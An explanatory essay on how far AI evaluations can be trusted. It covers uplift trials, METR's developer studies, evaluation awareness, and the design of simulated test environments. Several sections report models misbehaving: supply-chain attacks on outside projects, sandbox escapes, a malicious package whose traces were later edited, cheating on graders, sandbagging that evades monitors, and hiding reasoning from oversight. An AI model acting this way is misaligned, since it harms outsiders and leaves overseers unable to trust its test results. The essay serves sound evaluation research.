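Besides leaving out context, a test can put people at a disadvantage by giving them unfamiliar work or low pay. The person who ran the simulated vending machine was new to the business and its software. An experienced shopkeeper with familiar tools might have sold much more in the same five hours. Low pay can reduce effort or discourage skilled people from taking part.

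Time limits can have a large effect too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI help beat experts on three of four sets of biology questions. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues or AI systems. At work, they could have spent a day on a hard question or asked a colleague. The result therefore doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot is as useful in a laboratory as an expert.

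*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks AI developers to disclose how many people took part in a human baseline, how they were recruited, and how the test they took differed from the AI system's. Readers can then judge whether a low human score reflects the people's ability or the test conditions.

### A laboratory trial in which AI help made little difference

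An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on their own in a physical laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

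The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for this result to show much about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI help and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

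The other outcomes suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI help succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate stages across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added later, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

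The difference in cell culture becomes statistically significant if we count only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But people dropped out after random assignment, so those who stayed in the two groups may no longer be comparable. It is reassuring that 64 people remained in each group, though people may still have left the two groups for different reasons.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that do very well on biology benchmarks didn't help more here. First, experts write the benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Second, participants may have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph to a model. However, people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a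 manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial was easier than the real situation in some ways and harder in others. Participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, some of the work was simplified, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But they weren't allowed to email anyone, post questions on forums or study the subject at home. The success rates are therefore neither lower nor upper bounds on what novices could do outside the trial. The ban on asking people for help may also have made the models look more useful than they would otherwise be, because a model can partly replace an experienced friend.

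### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. AI help raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but the interval they give, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. At 5% and 17%, the AI group was about 3.4 times as accurate.

The results for six of the eight sets come from just ten people, who answered some questions with AI help and some without. Some participants in the trial had experience testing or prompting language models, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

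On one of the other tasks, AI help made no significant difference, with average scores of 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. They suspect that the models had helped on other tasks partly by finding information, which was unnecessary here. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, which makes the result harder to interpret.

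The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, as in the trial of medical chatbots with members of the public. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while assisted novices scored 0.25. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 0.28 and the best model scored 0.21. A few participants found that exam's questions online, which may explain part of the novices' advantage.

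### What the two biology trials show together

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Outcome | Completed all three core tasks | Share of answers correct |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Internet and AI models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

One possible reading of this table is that AI models help novices answer questions about biology but not do laboratory work. The odds ratio is about 0.8 in the laboratory trial and 4.2 in the computer trial. If the true values were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably not just chance. Even for cell culture, where the laboratory group gained the most, the odds ratio is only about 1.8.

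But the trials differ in much more than whether people worked with their hands. Success in the laboratory meant completing three tasks over several weeks rather than answering one question, and a single mistake could spoil days of work. The participants were different too. Both groups had access to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

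A better experiment would give the same people written questions about a laboratory task and then have them do the task, with and without AI help. If AI help improved their answers but not their laboratory work, we could be more confident that the difficulty lay in the physical work. Until then, the computer-based trial is good evidence that these models helped novices with written questions, but weak evidence about what novices could do in a laboratory. We can't tell from either trial how much newer models would help.

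### RAND's trial of computer attacks

Physical skill can't explain every disappointing uplift result, because a trial of cyberattacks also found little benefit from AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND trial of 157 people, ranging from novices to people with technical skills. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included three simulated attacks, each with several stages.

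AI help made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks with or without it, so we can't learn much about its value from those attacks. On the easiest attack, AI help raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. The novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think this may be because AI gave them the basic skills or motivation to continue.

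Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI help, though this difference was not statistically significant either. The true benefit could be larger if AI help allowed some weaker novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, because they would lower the AI group's average speed.

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. A person with an unrestricted model might therefore have gained more. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, the developers' safety filters were off.

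The trial also measured what people could do with help, rather than what a model could do alone. Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks by itself, and someone who only has to start an agent like that may need much less skill than RAND's participants did. We therefore can't treat the trial's results as a limit on what novices can do with newer models.

### When AI slowed down experienced developers

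In early 2025, METR tested how AI tools affected real work. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

This result seemed to conflict with METR's own finding that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one or two hours. METR worried that readers would overgeneralise the result and conclude that AI tools weren't capable or useful (METR, 2025).

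Both results could be right, because the benchmark and the trial measured different things. The benchmark measured whether an agent working alone could pass an automatic check on a task, with the task's length based on how long it took people new to it. The trial measured how long developers took to finish familiar work to their own standard. Suppose a job takes a contractor an hour and the maintainer six minutes. If the maintainer needs four minutes to explain the job to an AI system and four to check the result, it takes a third longer with AI even when the system succeeds. The same system could save the contractor a lot of time.

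The 2025 result describes tools that have since changed. In August 2025, METR started another trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

### What happens when people won't work without AI

METR considers these newer figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

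Holding back tasks like these makes AI look less useful. A developer might have 20 tasks that each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts ten of them to five hours and makes no difference to the rest, it reduces the total from 200 hours to 150, or by 25%. If the developer holds back five of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes only the other 15, and AI reduces their total from 150 hours to 125, or by about 17%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for those 15 tasks, but the trial doesn't measure AI's effect on the five that were held back.

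Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had randomly assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

Lower pay may have added to the problem. METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first trial but only $50 in the second, so they had less reason to put up with working without AI. The change in results between the trials therefore reflects both better tools and a different selection of people and tasks.

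METR thinks that its new estimates are probably lower bounds on the time that AI saves. That is plausible, but not every error would make the estimates too low. Some developers said that the quality of their work, such as the amount of testing or documentation, differed when they used AI. If the work was worse, the time saved overstates the benefit. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

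*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and developers might change the result. Using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, it gets a speedup of about 20%. This figure depends on guesses about people and tasks that METR never observed.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer of those who like AI might agree to take part.

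To avoid asking anyone to give up AI, researchers can study what happens when a company adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) counts pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, at one such company. But nobody assigned the tools at random. The study also had no records of which bugs developers fixed or which features they released, so more pull requests could mean more useful work or the same work split into smaller pieces.

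## Whether knowing that a test is simulated changes the result

People behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. In 1962, the psychiatrist Martin Orne described asking acquaintances to do the experimenter a favour and, once they agreed, telling them to do five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others who agreed to take part in a brief experiment and got the same instruction asked "Where?" Orne also looked for a task so pointless that volunteers would give it up. He had them add up numbers on sheet after sheet and tear up each one when they finished it, but they carried on for hours, and many decided that it must be a test of endurance.

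Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let subjects guess what an experimenter hopes to find. Many subjects want the experiment to succeed, so they act on their guess. The result then partly reflects that guess and may not hold outside the experiment.

### How researchers look for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. OpenAI also uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have to look separately for the recognition and for its effect on behaviour.

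The simplest way to find out whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

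This shows that a model can recognise a test when somebody raises the question, but not that it would have considered the question unprompted. An experiment in AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* has the same limit, because AISI told the agent to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent named the institute, worked out an employee's full name and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI removed clues after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same information in other ways. Removing everything may not help either, because an empty environment is also a sign of a test.

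A model's answers about itself may also be false. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating on tests when asked.

Researchers can instead read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Developers now use other models to count remarks about being tested. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The first three rows cover coding tasks from OpenAI staff, and the last three cover deception and sabotage tests from Apollo Research, an outside organisation.

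| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original work | Several | 0.76% |
| Simulated repeat of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated repeat of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

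Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also said they suspected a test, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict what the models will do in real use.

These counts depend on how awareness is defined. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a simulated environment, so a stricter guide would give lower rates. The 0.76% rate for original work suggests that some remarks are false alarms, since nobody was testing the models during that work.

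A larger problem is that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote there. If a future model mentions tests less often, we can't tell from its reasoning alone whether it recognises fewer of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

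A probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect that the model recognizes a test even when the model doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a probe might be detecting some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as style. It also can't show whether the model uses the information.

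Researchers can measure how awareness of a test affects behaviour by giving a model the same tasks with and without a sign that it is being tested. This comparison will understate the effect if the model often recognises the test without the sign. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognises half of the tests without the sign and 90% with it, it will misbehave in 6% and 2.8% of runs, respectively. The measured difference is 3.2 percentage points, while the true effect of awareness is 8 points.

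### Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness mainly threatens tests of alignment, because a model may behave differently when people are watching. If a model succeeds in a capability test, it can do the task, whether or not it knew it was being tested. This was one reason they told their App Store agent that it was being evaluated. They also thought that concealing a test was becoming impractical, because a capable agent can often work out that it is being tested or may come across a published description of the experiment.

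Awareness of being tested can distort tests of propensity, but some good results are still informative. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had little time. However, if Astra would also have falsified data in 36% of runs when unaware of the test, awareness would have to prevent about 99.5% of those falsifications. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in only about half of the runs. Awareness could therefore explain the whole difference only if Astra recognised the test in nearly all runs of this simulation and often didn't say so.

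The same reasoning applies to a dispute over one of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer on a nearby server that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation is contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI replies, in effect, that this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from spotting the trap. Astra also left the server alone in the runs without such reasoning, so to explain those runs, the objection must assume that Astra was aware of the test without saying so.

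OpenAI's simulated repeat of its staff's coding work is harder to dismiss, because the tasks had been real. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn, had a model produce a new one, and had another model imitate the computer's responses. A judge shown the original and the simulated version picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, when 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Over 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, so voiced awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result.

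Anthropic's results are harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2's output also contains more suspicion of tests, which might account for some of the improvement. But Claude Opus 5.5's output contains less suspicion, and its rate was almost the same, at 3.3%.

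### Whether success still proves capability

Kapoor and colleagues' argument holds for successes but not for failures. A conscript who passes a hearing test can hear, but one who fails may be faking to avoid the army. AI testers call such deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade monitors built to detect it. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so unasked. Still, before concluding from a failed test that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers now have to rule out sandbagging as well as missing tools and small budgets.

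A success is evidence of ability only if the model did the task. A model that reasons about how a program will grade its work may find a way to pass without doing the task. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning this in its chain of thought.

A model may also succeed at something that it would refuse to do if it believed the situation was real. Suppose it breaks into a mock hospital network because it has concluded that no patients are involved. If the same actions would work on a real network, the model has the skill, and a version that didn't refuse could use it. But the success is very little evidence of whether the model would attack a real hospital when asked. Recognizing a simulation can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

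### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Orne and a colleague, Frederick Evans, reported in 1965 that volunteers would reach for a venomous snake, or throw acid at an assistant, when an experimenter told them to. The volunteers said afterwards that they had assumed nobody would get hurt. They were right, because glass shielded them from the snake and the experimenters had secretly replaced the acid. An AI agent that makes the same assumption can be wrong, as shown by the incidents in which agents reached real systems during security tests.

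The instructions in Irregular's tests said that there was no internet access, so an agent that believed them had some reason to conclude that any website it could reach was part of the simulation. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI observed that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then gone out of scope.

It is less clear what the agent believed in AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Digital Health Insights reports that the agent repeatedly weighed whether it was in a simulation or the real world. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This might suggest it thought the people were real, but an agent playing an attacker in a realistic exercise would have the same reason to hide its tracks.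 AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its analysis so far "presents a mixed picture".

An agent's statements may not show why it acted, even when they are clear. It might attack because it has concluded that the target is fake, or it might be pursuing the attack anyway and use that conclusion to justify it. Truthfully telling the agent that the target is real should stop it in the first case, but in the second it might find another justification.

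### An attack in which nothing was real

AISI then built a test that let an agent attempt the same kind of attack without being able to reach anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios that a language model wrote with guidance on what would bring out the behaviour. In each, an agent faced a hard hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and it appeared to have internet access by accident. In fact, another model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the response to every command. AISI ran each scenario five times and switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse.

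A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the intended target uses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was stuck on an earlier step, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

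The instructions listed the networks that the agent could attack but didn't mention the public internet. On the ten scenarios that had brought out the most misbehaviour in early testing, AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so most of them had depended on vague instructions.

On the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A human supervisor could have said no, so the test is a better imitation of an agent working alone than of one whose user answers questions.

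Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. It did so more often than the two older models, which may explain part of the increase. Souly and colleagues still find the behaviour concerning, because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. For example, it once declared a 64-character code fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

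OpenAI's system card reports that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of an earlier version of the test. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate in the new version was higher. If Astra attacked only when it recognized the simulation, we would expect more realism to lower the rate. But the two versions may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence against that explanation.

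Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test and much better in OpenAI's test with the planted server. Awareness of the simulation may explain this, because a model that suspects a trap may behave well, while one that thinks its victims are imaginary may be more willing to attack them. A simpler difference is that the target in OpenAI's test was a forbidden server inside the test environment, while the targets in AISI's test were outsiders on the internet. Neither test alone can show which model is safer in general.

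### From a simulated rate to a real one

The 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra attacks strangers in ordinary use. The scenarios were designed to combine a nearly hopeless hacking task, an open connection, vague limits and no misuse filters. Very few customers would create all of these conditions at once. Estimating the real rate would require knowing both how often they occur together and how Astra behaves when they do.

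AISI's incident provides the one rough comparison with live conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs there (2.9%), not far from its 6.3% rate in the simulation. But one case in 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. The live figure also counts any unsanctioned action, while the simulated one counts only attempts to deliver malicious code.

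We can also ask how much of the 29.2% awareness could explain. Let s be the share of runs in which Astra took its targets to be simulated. Even if it attacked in every one of those runs, its attack rate in the others would be at least

(0.292 − s) / (1 − s)

If s is 10%, Astra attacked in at least 21% of the runs in which it took the targets to be real. If s is 29.2% or more, that minimum is zero, so the total alone can't rule out that Astra attacked only when it took the targets to be simulated. Estimating s is hard because Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another.

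An agent that attacked only targets it believed were simulated could still harm real people, because it might sometimes be wrong about which targets are simulated. Astra's miscounted code was an error of this kind, although the target in that case really was simulated.

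## How to build a simulation that supports a valid conclusion

A simulation can differ from reality in some ways, but its builders need to know which differences could change the answer to their question. An invented example shows how they can find out. A company that sells appointment software to dentists wants to know whether an AI agent could fix the bugs its customers report. Its programmers have fixed 1,050 such bugs over three years.

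### State the claim

The claim "the agent can repair our software" is too vague to test. A company has to specify the bugs, the resources and what counts as a repair, and it helps to start from the decision the company has to make.

Suppose a programmer will review every fix before release. An acceptable fix saves 90 minutes of work, and an unacceptable one wastes 60 minutes of reviewing. If p is the agent's acceptance rate, the agent is worth using when 90p > 60(1 − p), or when p is above 40%. The claim to test is therefore that the agent, with $20 of model use and one attempt per bug, writes a fix that the maintainers accept for more than 40% of the bugs customers report.

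### List the differences

The company then compares its planned test with its real development system and marks the probable effect of each difference.

| Difference from the real system | Effect on the task |
|---|---|
| No internet connection | Harder |
| Nobody to answer questions | Harder |
| Testers have rewritten vague bug reports clearly | Easier |
| Nobody else is changing the code | Easier |
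| Automatic tests replace the maintainers' review | Unclear, since tests can accept bad fixes and reject unusual good ones |
| A small sample replaces the customer database | Unclear, since it is quicker to search but may lack the record that triggers the bug |

The claim determines which differences matter most. If the company wanted to show only that the agent can fix a certain bug, it could leave the obstacles in place. But its claim is about how often the agent succeeds, so overestimates and underestimates both matter.

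The company can often resolve an "unclear" entry by splitting it into two questions. It could check separately whether the tests accept bad fixes and whether they reject good ones, by running the tests on fixes that the maintainers have already judged.

### Confirm that the intended route works

Before testing the agent, someone should solve each task in the sandbox with only the files, tools and instructions the agent will have. The company can apply its own past fix and see whether the tests accept it. The instructions need checking too, because a mistake in AISI's prompts led an agent to believe it couldn't finish its task within the permitted scope.

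The company should also check that the tests reject an agent that does nothing. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. A stricter check is to submit a deliberately bad fix, such as one that hides an error message without correcting the error.

### Four ways to supply the internet

A programmer fixing a bug will probably download packages and read documentation. Testers can supply these in four ways.

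| Supply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Easy to repeat | Some tasks become impossible |
| Approved list of sites | The agent gets the packages and manuals that testers expect it to need | Testers can't foresee every need, and an approved server may offer a way out |
| Recorded copy | Every agent sees the same pages from the same date | The agent can't interact with live services, and missing pages may mislead it |
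| Live access with monitoring | The agent meets real sites and people | Sites change, answers may be online, and mistakes can affect outsiders |

No option is best for every test. WebAgentLab's *WebForge* describes the basic trade-off for agents that use browsers: live websites change too much for repeatable tests, while controlled environments leave out the noise of the real web.

An agent restricted to an approved list of tools and servers can still reach other sites. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face through a flaw in the server that supplied their packages. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts: the tools an agent may use, the computer that hosts it and the network it can reach. Testers therefore have to consider what an agent could do with the approved tools and servers, as well as which sites it can visit.

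Monitoring live access is useful only if the monitor can stop an action before it takes effect. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published during Irregular's test had run on 15 systems within about an hour. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* warns that even without an attack, an agent on a live website may change real data, break the site's rules or get blocked.

For the dental software, I would use a recorded copy of the relevant package servers and manuals, dated just before the company fixed each bug. The agent could then use what a programmer had at the time but couldn't install a later package that removes the bug. The company should log every request for a page outside the copy. By the reasoning behind the simulation lemma, if the agent makes such requests in 2% of runs, the missing pages can't change the success rate by more than two percentage points.

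### Google's imitation web

Testers can also build an imitation of the web. In November 2026, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* described thousands of simulated websites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. The company uses them to test Chrome's "auto browse" feature, in which an agent clicks, scrolls and fills in forms for a user.

When the agent requests a site such as YouTube at its real address, the sandbox intercepts the request and sends it to a local program, which returns an imitation page. Chrome would normally block this, because attackers use the same method to impersonate websites. Google installed its own certificate authority in the test browser so that Chrome accepts the imitation's proof of identity.

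A person describes what a user might do on a site, and AI agents build the site. One agent writes the specification and another writes the code. Others then click through the pages looking for faults, and the coding agent fixes what they find. Each site remembers what a visitor has done, but every test starts from the same clean state.

Google made this effort partly because small details had shown the models that they were being tested, such as an address on a test domain or a site that felt static or half finished. Mediasat reports that models also often noticed a parameter in the page's address, which the engineers had used to select each attack. The engineers now send this information in a part of the request that doesn't appear in the address.

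The attacks are mostly prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a page to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. An engineer can write and test a few dozen a day by hand. With the imitation web, the number rises to more than 1,000, according to Mediasat.

### What the imitation web still leaves out

The imitation shops have no real sellers, and nobody on the imitation social networks has anything to lose. Every run starts from the same state, so a test won't include the changes and failures of the live web unless someone adds them. AI agents built the sites, which may make them unusually easy for AI agents to use. A badly designed page on a real dentist's website may be confusing in a way that no model would have produced.

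The attacks have the same limit. A thousand variants from one automated system may cover fewer ideas than thirty attacks by people trying to steal money. An agent that resists all thousand has passed a demanding test, but its success rate on that test isn't an estimate of its success rate against criminals.

It may also be hard to hide the test from a different kind of agent. Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026) reports Google's statement that the agents it has tested have no cyber capabilities. According to Mediasat, the same design could be extended to coding agents. But a coding agent with a command line could inspect a site's certificate and see that an unfamiliar authority had signed it. The dental company would have to hide that clue too, or tell the agent that it is working in a test copy.

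### Switch one difference on and off

To find out how much a difference matters, testers can run the same tasks with and without it, keeping everything else the same. The dental company could give the agent the customers' original bug reports in one set of runs and the rewritten reports in another, using the same model, budget and tests in both.

Varying the conditions of a test can reveal the effect of those that testers barely think about. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest allowances of computing resources. The developers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 have since run its tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, to find limits that don't affect the score.

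Detecting small effects requires repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt they used, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A change in conditions that appears to add three points may therefore have had no effect.

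Differences can also interact. Documentation might add two points to the score when the agent has a $5 budget and ten when it has $20, because only the agent with $20 can afford to read it. If the company suspects an interaction, it should test all four combinations of documentation and budget.

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to study faulty systems, with 382 tasks from jobs such as hospital triage and parcel delivery. The average success rate of nine agents was 67.5% without added faults, 62.6% with obvious errors such as timeout messages, and 53.4% when the system silently left out some of the data. A simulation with only clean data, or only obvious errors, would miss the larger drop caused by missing data.

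### When a language model invents the environment

OccuBench uses a language model in place of working systems such as a hospital database or a delivery system. The model generates the response to each of the agent's actions from a description of the workplace. This makes it possible to simulate jobs for which no public test system exists, but the responses can contradict the description.

Hu and colleagues tested eight agents in environments simulated by three models. The agents succeeded 67.9% of the time on average when Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated the environment, 63.4% with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus and only 29.3% with GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents in all three environments, so a model that does the tasks well isn't necessarily good at simulating the environment.

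Hu and colleagues describe three errors by GPT-5.2, each of which made Claude Opus 4.6 fail a task it had passed with Gemini as the simulator. In a hospital task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and Claude put a patient in one of them. In a support team task, GPT-5.2 left out the database specialist who should have taken over a ticket. In a shop task, it refused a return because the deadline had passed, a rule that they say was not part of the task.

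Judging by the logs in the paper, the explanation is more complicated. In the hospital, the invented rooms created a temptation, but the agent also disobeyed its instructions to use the room that another patient had just left. In the support team, the agent asked Gemini for staff at tier 2 or above but asked GPT-5.2 only for tier 3 or above. The missing specialist was at tier 2, so GPT-5.2 was right to leave him out. In the shop, both simulators had told the agent that customers had 30 days to return an order. The order was more than two years old, so the refusal was arguably the more realistic response.

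These three cases don't explain the whole drop to 29.3%. Hu and colleagues had also used only Gemini as the simulator when they checked that the tasks were solvable, which puts any other simulator at a disadvantage. They recommend repeating that check whenever testers change the simulator.

The rankings varied less than the scores. Gemini and Qwen gave the same order for 24 of the 28 pairs of agents. Even Gemini and GPT-5.2 gave the same order for 21 pairs, although the success rates were far apart. OccuBench is therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often one would succeed in a hospital.

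### Read the logs

The score alone could not show that the agent asked for the wrong tier of staff. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should routinely examine what the agent was told, what it did and how its work was graded.

They demonstrated this on the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved, especially those on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Language models then judged whether each result should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

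Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that the 13 agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents had consistently solved only about 2% of the faulty tasks. Their failures on those tasks were not evidence of inability, but we can't conclude that they would have solved 40% of them if the tasks had been sound. The search for faulty tasks started with tasks that agents failed, so it would probably have missed tasks that were too easy to pass.

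Logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something against the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark needs this, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The many examples of agents cheating in tests support their argument. The outcome of a test isn't enough on its own, because a tester wants to predict other outcomes, and an agent that passed by exploiting a quirk of the test may not pass again.

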